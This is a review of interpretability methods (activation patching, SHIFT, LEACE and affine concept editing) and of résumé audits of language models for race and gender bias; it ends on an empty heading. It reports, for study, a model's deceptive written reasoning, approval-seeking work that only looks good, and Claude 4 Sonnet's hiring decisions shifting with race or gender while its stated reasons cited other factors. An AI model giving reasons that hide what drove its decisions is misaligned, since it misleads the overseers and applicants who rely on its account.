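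Researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads and published the work at the ICLR conference in 2023. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup heads took over the copying only when the researchers disabled the name movers. They look unimportant in a working model, and the team found them only by disabling groups of heads together.

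Zhang and Nanda call activation patching a standard technique in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), citing Vig and colleagues, but they found that the results depend on how researchers apply it. When they repeated the work on facts, corrupting the prompt with noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" did. Noise may push a model into states that it never reaches on real text, so they recommend replacing words, as Vig and colleagues had done.

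This history is easy to miss because the method has many names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among them. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) makes the connection explicit by organising the field of causal interpretability around the choice of mediator.

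### Truth, deception and bias

Alignment researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce behaviour they would want to detect or prevent. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes it among interpretability's main methods of intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how Marks and Tegmark used it to locate representations of truth in Meta's LLaMA-2 model.

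*The Point of No Return* (2026) turns to deception in a model's written reasoning. It compares a deceptive continuation with an honest one, and ranks attention heads by how much the output would change if each head's activations came from the honest version. Patching every head separately takes many runs, so the researchers estimate the effects with a shortcut called attribution patching:

score of a head ≈ sum over the sentence of (honest activation − deceptive activation) · gradient

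The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the head's deceptive activation changes. The shortcut assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so it may be wrong where the honest and deceptive activations are far apart. The sum covers the words of the sentence in which the model commits to the deception. The researchers then patch the honest activations into that whole sentence.

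Researchers still use these methods to study bias. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) scores the connections between components in GPT-2 and Llama-2 by how much they contribute to gender and demographic bias. In the large version of GPT-2, the highest-scoring connection for every kind of bias tested ran from the last layer to the output. This narrows the search very little, because the last layer contributes directly to every prediction. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects groups of attention heads that carry gender bias together, in models including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. One reason to select groups is that changing two heads at once can have a different effect from the sum of changing each separately.

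### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argued in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the problem also affects scores for single components. The usual score for a component mixes its own effect with its interaction with the rest of the model.

An example from Pearl shows how this happens. A patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin does nothing on its own. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and let Y(drug, aspirin) be its value for each combination of the two. Then Y(yes, yes) = 1, and the other three combinations give 0.

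There are two ways to measure the part that aspirin plays. One starts with the treated patient and takes the aspirin away, which lowers Y from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The other starts with the untreated patient and adds aspirin, which changes nothing, an effect of 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the second the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference is the interaction (INT):

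NIE = PIE + INT

For a model, let a be the original input and a′ the altered one, and let Y(input, component) be the output when the component has the activation it would have for the second item. The terms are:

NIE = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

PIE = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

INT = Y(a, a) − Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a′) + Y(a′, a′)

For the patient, INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole natural indirect effect is interaction. Interaction can easily arise in language models too, because each component adds its output to a running total, the rest of the network adds to the same total by other routes, and later layers process the sum in ways that are not additive.

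Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. With "nurse" as the baseline, they put the "man" activation into the nurse run, which gives the pure effect, as does Meng and colleagues' restored run. The claim that interaction "has been present in every activation patching study" is therefore stronger than Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own proof allows. The criticism applies to the opposite procedure, which puts an altered activation into an otherwise normal run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that this procedure is now the default way to rank components.

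To see how much the choice matters, they scored every attention head both ways and compared the two rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, the correlation was 0.603 in GPT-2 small. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It was 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

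### Why similar prompts give more reliable rankings

The high correlation for nearly identical prompts follows from a formula that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. H is the average curvature of the function that turns their sum into the final output. If that function were linear, H would be zero and there would be no interaction.

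Similar prompts make both changes small, and the interaction depends on their product. If both changes halve and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to a quarter of its original size, while the component's own effect falls only to about half. The component's own effect therefore accounts for a larger share of the score.

This supports Vig and colleagues' results for attention heads, which came from changing "she" to "he". They had assumed that interaction was small, and they checked this on these sentences by measuring each head's indirect effect from both starting points. A line fitted to the pairs of measurements had a slope of 1.04, where exact agreement would give 1. Their neuron results have less support, because "nurse" and "man" differ more than "she" and "he" do, and because the neurons' joint effect was much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

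However, choosing similar prompts can hide components that help with the task. In the name task, swapping the two names makes the rankings agree closely, with a correlation of 0.919, but it also pushes all four "induction" heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. One of them ranks second when the altered prompt uses three unrelated names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so many of the components that detect repetition behave as before, and patching them reveals little.

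Switching to the pure effect does not solve the problem either. One name-mover head has the highest pure effect, at 2.575, while its natural effect is only 0.294 because other heads compensate when it is changed. But the pure effect is close to zero for the heads that detect repetition, which matter only when later heads use their results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about how components work together. A low score from either method is weak evidence that someone trying to disable a harmful behaviour can ignore a component.

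### Gender bias in models that read images

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied the method to gender bias again, this time in models that take both images and text. They showed eight such models photographs of people at work and asked, for example, whether there was a male nurse in the photo. They then asked about the opposite gender and measured how the probability of "yes" changed. To find where the change arose, they ran the second question while moving one layer's activations partway back to their values for the first.

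Layers that process language generally had more influence than layers that process the image. In the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for about 65% of the total effect on one set of photographs, compared with about 35% for the image layers tested. These shares overlap because information passes through one layer after another, and they also depend on the question. In InstructBLIP-7B, the image layers had almost no influence when the question named an occupation, but had more influence than the language layers when it did not.

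These measurements are weaker evidence of bias than the paper's framing suggests. The first question names the person's true gender and the second names the wrong one, so an accurate model should answer "yes" and then "no". A model that recognised gender perfectly would show a very large total effect even if it had no stereotype about nurses. As with "nurse" and "man" in GPT-2, the method finds where the model processes gender, and whether that tests for bias depends on the choice of outcome. The indirect effect here also includes interaction.

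Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the layers with the largest indirect effects were the best ones to change. They weakened the weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time, and measured the change in a bias score that started at 0.326. Weakening the layer with the second-largest indirect effect changed the score by only 0.003, while weakening an image layer with little more than half that effect changed it by 0.183. Across the six layers, the correlation between indirect effect and change in bias was 0.33, though six points are too few to estimate it well.

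The large changes from weakening the image layers may not be improvements. Zhao and colleagues warn that weakening those layers may damage the model's ability to use the photograph, and they did not test how well the model still performed other tasks. Their score is also an odd measure of bias. It is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, and they count a rise as an improvement. The near-zero result for the middle language layer is easier to interpret. Patching that layer changed the model's answers, but weakening it hardly did, so an auditor cannot assume that the place where patching has the most effect is the right place for a repair, whether by changing weights or by removing the concept of gender from the activations.

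## Removing gender from a classifier that reads biographies

A layer of a language model does many jobs at once, so an auditor who wants to remove gender needs smaller parts to change, preferably ones a person can read. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) split a small language model's activations into such parts and switched off the ones that carried gender. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), changed a classifier that mostly sorted people by gender into one that mostly sorted them by profession. It needed no labelled examples in which sorting by gender and sorting by profession would give different answers.

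### A training set where gender gives the answer

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019 to study gender bias. Each biography is labeled with a gender, male or female, and one of 28 professions. The version used in *MUtE* (2026) contains 399,423 biographies. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), men account for 53.7% of the data and professors for 30%.

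Marks and colleagues kept only the biographies of professors and nurses. They trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so gender always predicted the right answer in the training data. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was linear, meaning that it computed a weighted sum of its inputs, which were activations from Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters.

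On the balanced test set, the classifier got 61.9% of professions right. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A perfect classifier of professions would match gender 50% of the time, because half the nurses are men and half the professors are women. In the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, only 24.4% of the answers were right.

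These figures also show how the classifier did on each half of the test set. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on male nurses and female professors. For a male nurse or a female professor, the wrong profession is the right gender, so:

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2 = 61.9%

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 87.4%

Solving the two equations gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%. A developer who tested the classifier on more people like those in the training set would have thought it almost perfect.

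### Features that a person can read

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model, each v is a direction, called a feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total of the f values, so most f values are zero for any given word. Each dictionary for Pythia-70M has 32,768 features to describe 512 activations. Crowdworkers rated the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The dictionaries are incomplete, since the error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

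SHIFT uses these features in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's success on the training data depends on each feature, by asking how the probability of the right label would change if the feature were zero. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version of the gradient shortcut behind attribution patching, with gradients taken at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This gave them 67 features.
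2. Read each feature. The researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly in The Pile, a large public collection of text, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the model runs.
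4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses.

The table gives the results on the balanced test set. For the two rows marked "chosen with labels", the researchers used the test set's gender labels, which SHIFT is not allowed to use, to find the 55 features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
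|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with labels, and better for the worst group. Choosing neurons worked much worse, even with the labels. The researchers also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

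The retraining result is more surprising because gender still predicted the training labels perfectly, so retraining could have taught the classifier to use gender again. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, to 52.0%, presumably because the remaining activations contained too little information about gender to be useful.

### Approval and good behaviour

Marks and colleagues meant their experiment to represent an alignment problem. Developers often train language models with people's ratings of the models' answers as the reward. When people can judge the work well, approval and good behaviour predict the ratings equally well, so a model could learn to aim for either. On tasks too hard for people to judge, the two can differ, and a model that had learned to win approval might produce work that only looks good. In the experiment, gender represents approval and profession represents good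 behaviour. Male nurses and female professors represent the hard tasks, because for them gender and profession predict different labels.

Most remedies for unintended signals need labelled examples in which the signal and the right answer disagree. For instance, a developer with some labelled biographies of male nurses could give them extra weight in training. But people can't supply correct labels for work they can't judge. Marks and colleagues also object to the usual framing of the problem. They think an unintended signal is wrong because nobody intended it, however well it predicts.

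The experiment is an easy version of the alignment problem, mainly because people can distinguish its features by reading the passages that activate them. Anyone can tell a feature for women's pronouns from one for hospital work, but features for "this is true" and "an expert would believe this" would respond to nearly the same passages, and reading those might not separate them. The researchers had also built the training set themselves, so they knew to look for gender. They used no extra labels, but they interpreted the features using general text, which almost certainly mentions some male nurses and so can help separate gender from profession.

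### Larger models and simpler methods

*Sparse Feature Circuits* tested SHIFT on one small model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same task for two larger Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also introduced CircuitLasso, which finds the important features by fitting a single regression with few non-zero weights, instead of estimating the effect of switching each feature off. A person still has to read the features and pick out the ones about gender.

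Each cell in the table gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. In concept bottleneck probing, the classifier's only input is how closely the activations match a list of concepts. Sparse probing fits a classifier to a small number of features.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
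| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 84.0% / 70.0% | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |

Without retraining, SHIFT does much worse on the larger models. Gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B fell from 79.5% to 51.6%, so the edit did remove gender, but profession accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. If Yin and colleagues scored gender the same way as Marks and colleagues, the equations above explain why. The edit also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.1% to 74.4%, though retraining repaired the damage.

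SHIFT's lead over the simpler methods also shrinks. With retraining, it beat sparse probing by 9.1 points of profession accuracy on Pythia-70M but by only 1.0 point on Gemma-2-9B, where sparse probing did slightly better for the worst group. If the aim is only a fairer classifier of nurses and professors, reading features adds little on the largest model, though it still lets the auditor learn what the classifier was using. CircuitLasso makes the search faster, taking 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B compared with 908 for SHIFT, but neither figure includes the time people spend reading features.

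Better dictionaries may also help. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained their autoencoders further on text that resembled five of the biographies, so that the dictionary would cover concepts too rare for a general one. Using these autoencoders in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. But the researchers used the balanced set's labels to choose which features to remove, so their result doesn't show whether the new features are easier for a person to judge.

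### Erasing a direction

Fairness researchers had been removing gender from models for years before SHIFT, using a method that needs gender labels but does not require anyone to interpret the model's features. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They found the direction along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ, then removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained. Words with the same stereotype still clustered together, and a classifier could distinguish male-stereotyped words from female-stereotyped ones.

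Gender evidently occupied more than one direction. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats until no such classifier succeeds. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round may also remove something useful. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues measured how much is removed when the target is a word's part of speech. Their own method removed 17 dimensions from the activations of the language model BERT. Nullspace projection had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing.

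LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) depends on a simple condition. No linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer if, and only if, every group has the same average activations:

E[X | man] = E[X | woman]

where X is the list of activations and E is the average. To see why, note that a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average member. If the averages are equal, the classifier gives men and women the same output on average. Its outputs can still vary from person to person, but under the usual (convex) ways of scoring errors, variation that doesn't track gender can only make the score worse.

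LEACE makes the average activations for men's and women's biographies equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with gender, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes a single direction.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios with BERT. After the edit, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared the share of women and the share of men in each profession whom the classifier labeled correctly. The typical gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction.

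A classifier can treat women and men in the same profession differently even when no linear classifier can detect gender. One reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for women and men across the whole population, while the difference in treatment is measured within each profession.

### Why the two kinds of erasure conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proved that when profession and gender are correlated, erasing gender from the activations both across everyone and within each profession also removes all the linear information about profession.

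A small example shows the conflict. Take 100 men, of whom 80 are professors and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are professors and 80 are nurses. A perfect score for profession gives every professor 1 and every nurse 0. Within each profession it contains no information about gender. But men average 0.8 and women average 0.2, so the score fails the condition of equal averages. One way to repair it is to add 0.6 to every woman's score:

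| Group | People | Original score | Score with equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Female professors | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 0 | 0.6 |

Men and women now both average 0.8. But a nurse who scores 0.6 is a woman and a nurse who scores 0 is a man, so the adjusted score reveals gender within each profession. It also separates professors from nurses less well, because the gap between the two largest groups, male professors and female nurses, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

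Other repairs fail too, for a general reason. Let β be the share of professors among men minus the share among women, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a score's average within each profession is the same for both genders, then:

average for men − average for women = β × (average for professors − average for nurses)

Erasing gender across the whole population makes the left side of the equation zero. Since β is not zero, professors and nurses must then have the same average score.

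The proof covers linear scores and assumes that all four combinations of profession and gender occur. A version of the result also holds for any classifier, and He and colleagues point out that this version is a known conflict between two definitions of fairness. One requires a score to be independent of gender overall, and the other requires it to be independent of gender among people with the same true label.

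The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which shows that they have already been treated. Tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs (β is about 0.77). On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870. A standard check, which trains a linear classifier to find the tube in the data used to fit LEACE, gave exactly 0.5, as it would if the tube were hidden.

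He and colleagues also tested a version of LEACE that removes differences only within each diagnosis. It kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.865 and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis, with an attacker's score of 0.767. It is not designed to hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the benefit appeared mainly where the attributes were strongly correlated and was not statistically significant overall.

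Leaving that association in place makes sense for a hospital that shares data for diagnosis. The decision is harder for gender and profession, because the association between them may itself be the product of discrimination. An auditor who wants men and women to have equal average scores needs to erase gender across the population, while one who wants equal treatment for people in the same profession needs to erase it within each profession.

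SHIFT's training set is a more extreme case that falls outside the proof. It contains no male nurses or female professors, so an eraser cannot measure how men and women differ within a profession. Erasing gender across the population would make the average activations of male professors and female nurses equal, so a linear classifier could not tell the professions apart. The researchers could separate gender from profession only by judging what each feature meant.

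SHIFT's test set avoids the conflict because profession and gender are uncorrelated in it. A gender accuracy near 50% is therefore a good result on that set. It would not be a good result for the 200 people in the example, because a perfect classifier of professions would match their gender 80% of the time.

Both versions of LEACE also protect only against linear classifiers. On new photographs of celebrities, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554 after LEACE, depending on the model that produced the activations. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

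### When more awareness of race reduces bias

Erasure assumes that a model will be less biased if it cannot represent the protected attribute. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where a model was more biased when it did not represent the attribute. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with a version trained further to be helpful and safe, which they call aligned. They used 9,232 prompts. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

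The additional training reduced explicit bias, measured as the share of answers that agreed with a negative association for "black", from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the base model leaned slightly towards race. They argue that the aligned model does not recognise the implicit prompts as being about race, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes has no effect.

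If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Further training on 431 examples that treated the two words as races also lowered implicit bias, to 42.4%. Training only the early layers gave almost the same result and reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. When all the layers or only the late ones were trained, the model failed to answer in about 17% of responses to the explicit tests, compared with 0.7% before.

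The activation experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the training is, because some of the 431 training examples described racial disparities at work and may have taught the model to be careful about racism as well as to notice race. It is also somewhat unclear what the implicit prompts measure. A model that reads "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count such an answer as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for a product, but meeting it does not show that the model associates Black people with guns.

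The finding is compatible with SHIFT because the two models used the attribute differently. The biography classifier used gender directly to predict profession, so removing it helped. In Llama 3, representing race seems to have triggered a learned correction, which erasing race would probably have disabled. The failure was also limited to ambiguous words. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model gave the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time.

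## Testing language models on job applications that differ only in race or gender

The word pairs in *Aligned but Blind* show what a model associates with race, but not how it would treat an applicant. Auditors measure treatment with the résumé audit, a paired test that economists developed to study human employers. Only the name on a résumé suggests the applicant's race or gender.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

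The best-known résumé audit is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003). In 2001 and 2002, the two economists sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They chose the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Jerome, for example, because many people did not recognise it as a Black name.

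Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name brought 50% more callbacks, about as many as eight extra years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. A name can suggest social class, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who chose it.

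About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody back, which revealed nothing about their preferences. The evidence of discrimination comes from the remaining employers. Of all employers, 8.4% favoured White applicants and 3.5% favoured Black applicants.

### From employers to language models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 70 short scenarios that each ended in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they replaced the stated race and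 gender with a name.

They measured discrimination in log odds:

score = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the model's probability of "yes" for the person in question and p₀ is its probability for a White man of 60. A score of 1 means that if p₀ is 50%, p₁ is 73%. The researchers preferred log odds to a plain difference in probability because a probability near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

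Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over White people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when only a name suggested race, and for Black names the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Simple instructions removed most of the bias. One of the best told the model that discrimination was illegal. Another asked it to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals. But Tamkin and colleagues warned that their scenarios were only a paragraph long, and that the results could change if people gave a model whole résumés or other long documents.

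### Adding a real company

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this warning was justified. They took 111 real IT résumés and added a name and pronouns to each, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)". They told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement that hiring should not favour any group. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with the same résumés, averaged over the four instructions.

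With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the instructions kept the racial gap below or close to 2 points in every model. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. One addition gave the company's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In another, they told the model that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and that it should accept only those in roughly the top 10%.

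Adding these details produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With Meta's text, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the selective hiring rule. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller. For some combinations of model, company and instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

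Meta's careers page includes passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority applicants. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, gaps of similar size remained. The models also favoured Black and female applicants for a job at Palantir in Texas.

In another test, the researchers removed names and other personal details and added one line saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, so hiding names may not prevent this bias. However, a college also suggests things other than race, such as prestige and social background.

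Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a reason in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but neither appeared as a factor in its reasoning. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her long experience, engineering degree and leadership. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing his government background and the résumé's outdated format, although it had raised much the same concerns about Williams.

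### How much of the change is arithmetic

Some of the difference between the simple and realistic tests may come from the share of applicants the models accepted. A model that accepts everyone or rejects everyone shows no racial gap. In the simple tests, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants. In the realistic tests, Mistral accepted only 40%, so a much larger gap was possible.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the larger gap. If race shifted Mistral's log odds of acceptance by the same amount in both tests, a gap of 2 points at an acceptance rate of 87% would become about 4 points at 40%. The measured gap was 11 points, so the added details probably made the model more sensitive to race as well as more selective. A fairness auditor would care about the 11-point gap whatever its cause, because it affects who gets interviews. But an auditor who tests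 a model that accepts nearly everyone could easily miss a bias that matters when jobs are scarce.

### Moving every activation to the midpoint

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They edited the activations of four open models with a method called affine concept editing. At each layer it works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts about two groups, such as White and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
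2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, so that activations which always vary a lot do not dominate. Then rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u). The product r · u measures how far r lies along u.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation vector v to the halfway point:

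v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers made one such correction for race and another for gender, at every layer and every word.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the White average is (11, 7) and the Black average is (3, 1). The difference is (8, 6), which has length 10, so u = (0.8, 0.6). The White average lies at 11 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 13 along u and the Black average lies at 3, so the midpoint b is 8. If a new résumé produces the activations (10, 5), they lie at 11, which is 3 past the midpoint towards the White average. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6), leaving (7.6, 3.2), which lies at 8. It doesn't change anything the activations encode at right angles to u.

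An older method would set the activations to 0 instead of 8. In this example, 0 is well outside the range between the two groups, so later layers would receive unfamiliar inputs. In early trials, setting the value to 0 damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

The edit reduced bias to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It worked on real résumés with company details, even though the researchers had computed the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented scenarios. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only hint of race, which is the best evidence that the models were reacting to race in that test and not to some other difference between the colleges.

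The table shows what else changed, with the figures before and after the edit in each cell. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which researchers use as a rough measure of general ability.

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, simple prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
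| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of general ability ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising White applicants to the rate for Black applicants increases the overall average by half the racial gap, or 6 points if the gap is 12. Doing the same for gender adds at most another 6, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

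The researchers did not compare their edit with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, so the edit may be no better. They tested only Black and White applicants, and only men and women. The job descriptions were also thin. The Meta prompt mentioned "mid-level information technology roles" in three places and then described the company's culture at length, whereas a real advertisement would list the skills and duties needed to judge a résumé. An employer who rents a closed model can write instructions for it but can't edit its activations.

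### Smaller gaps in later models

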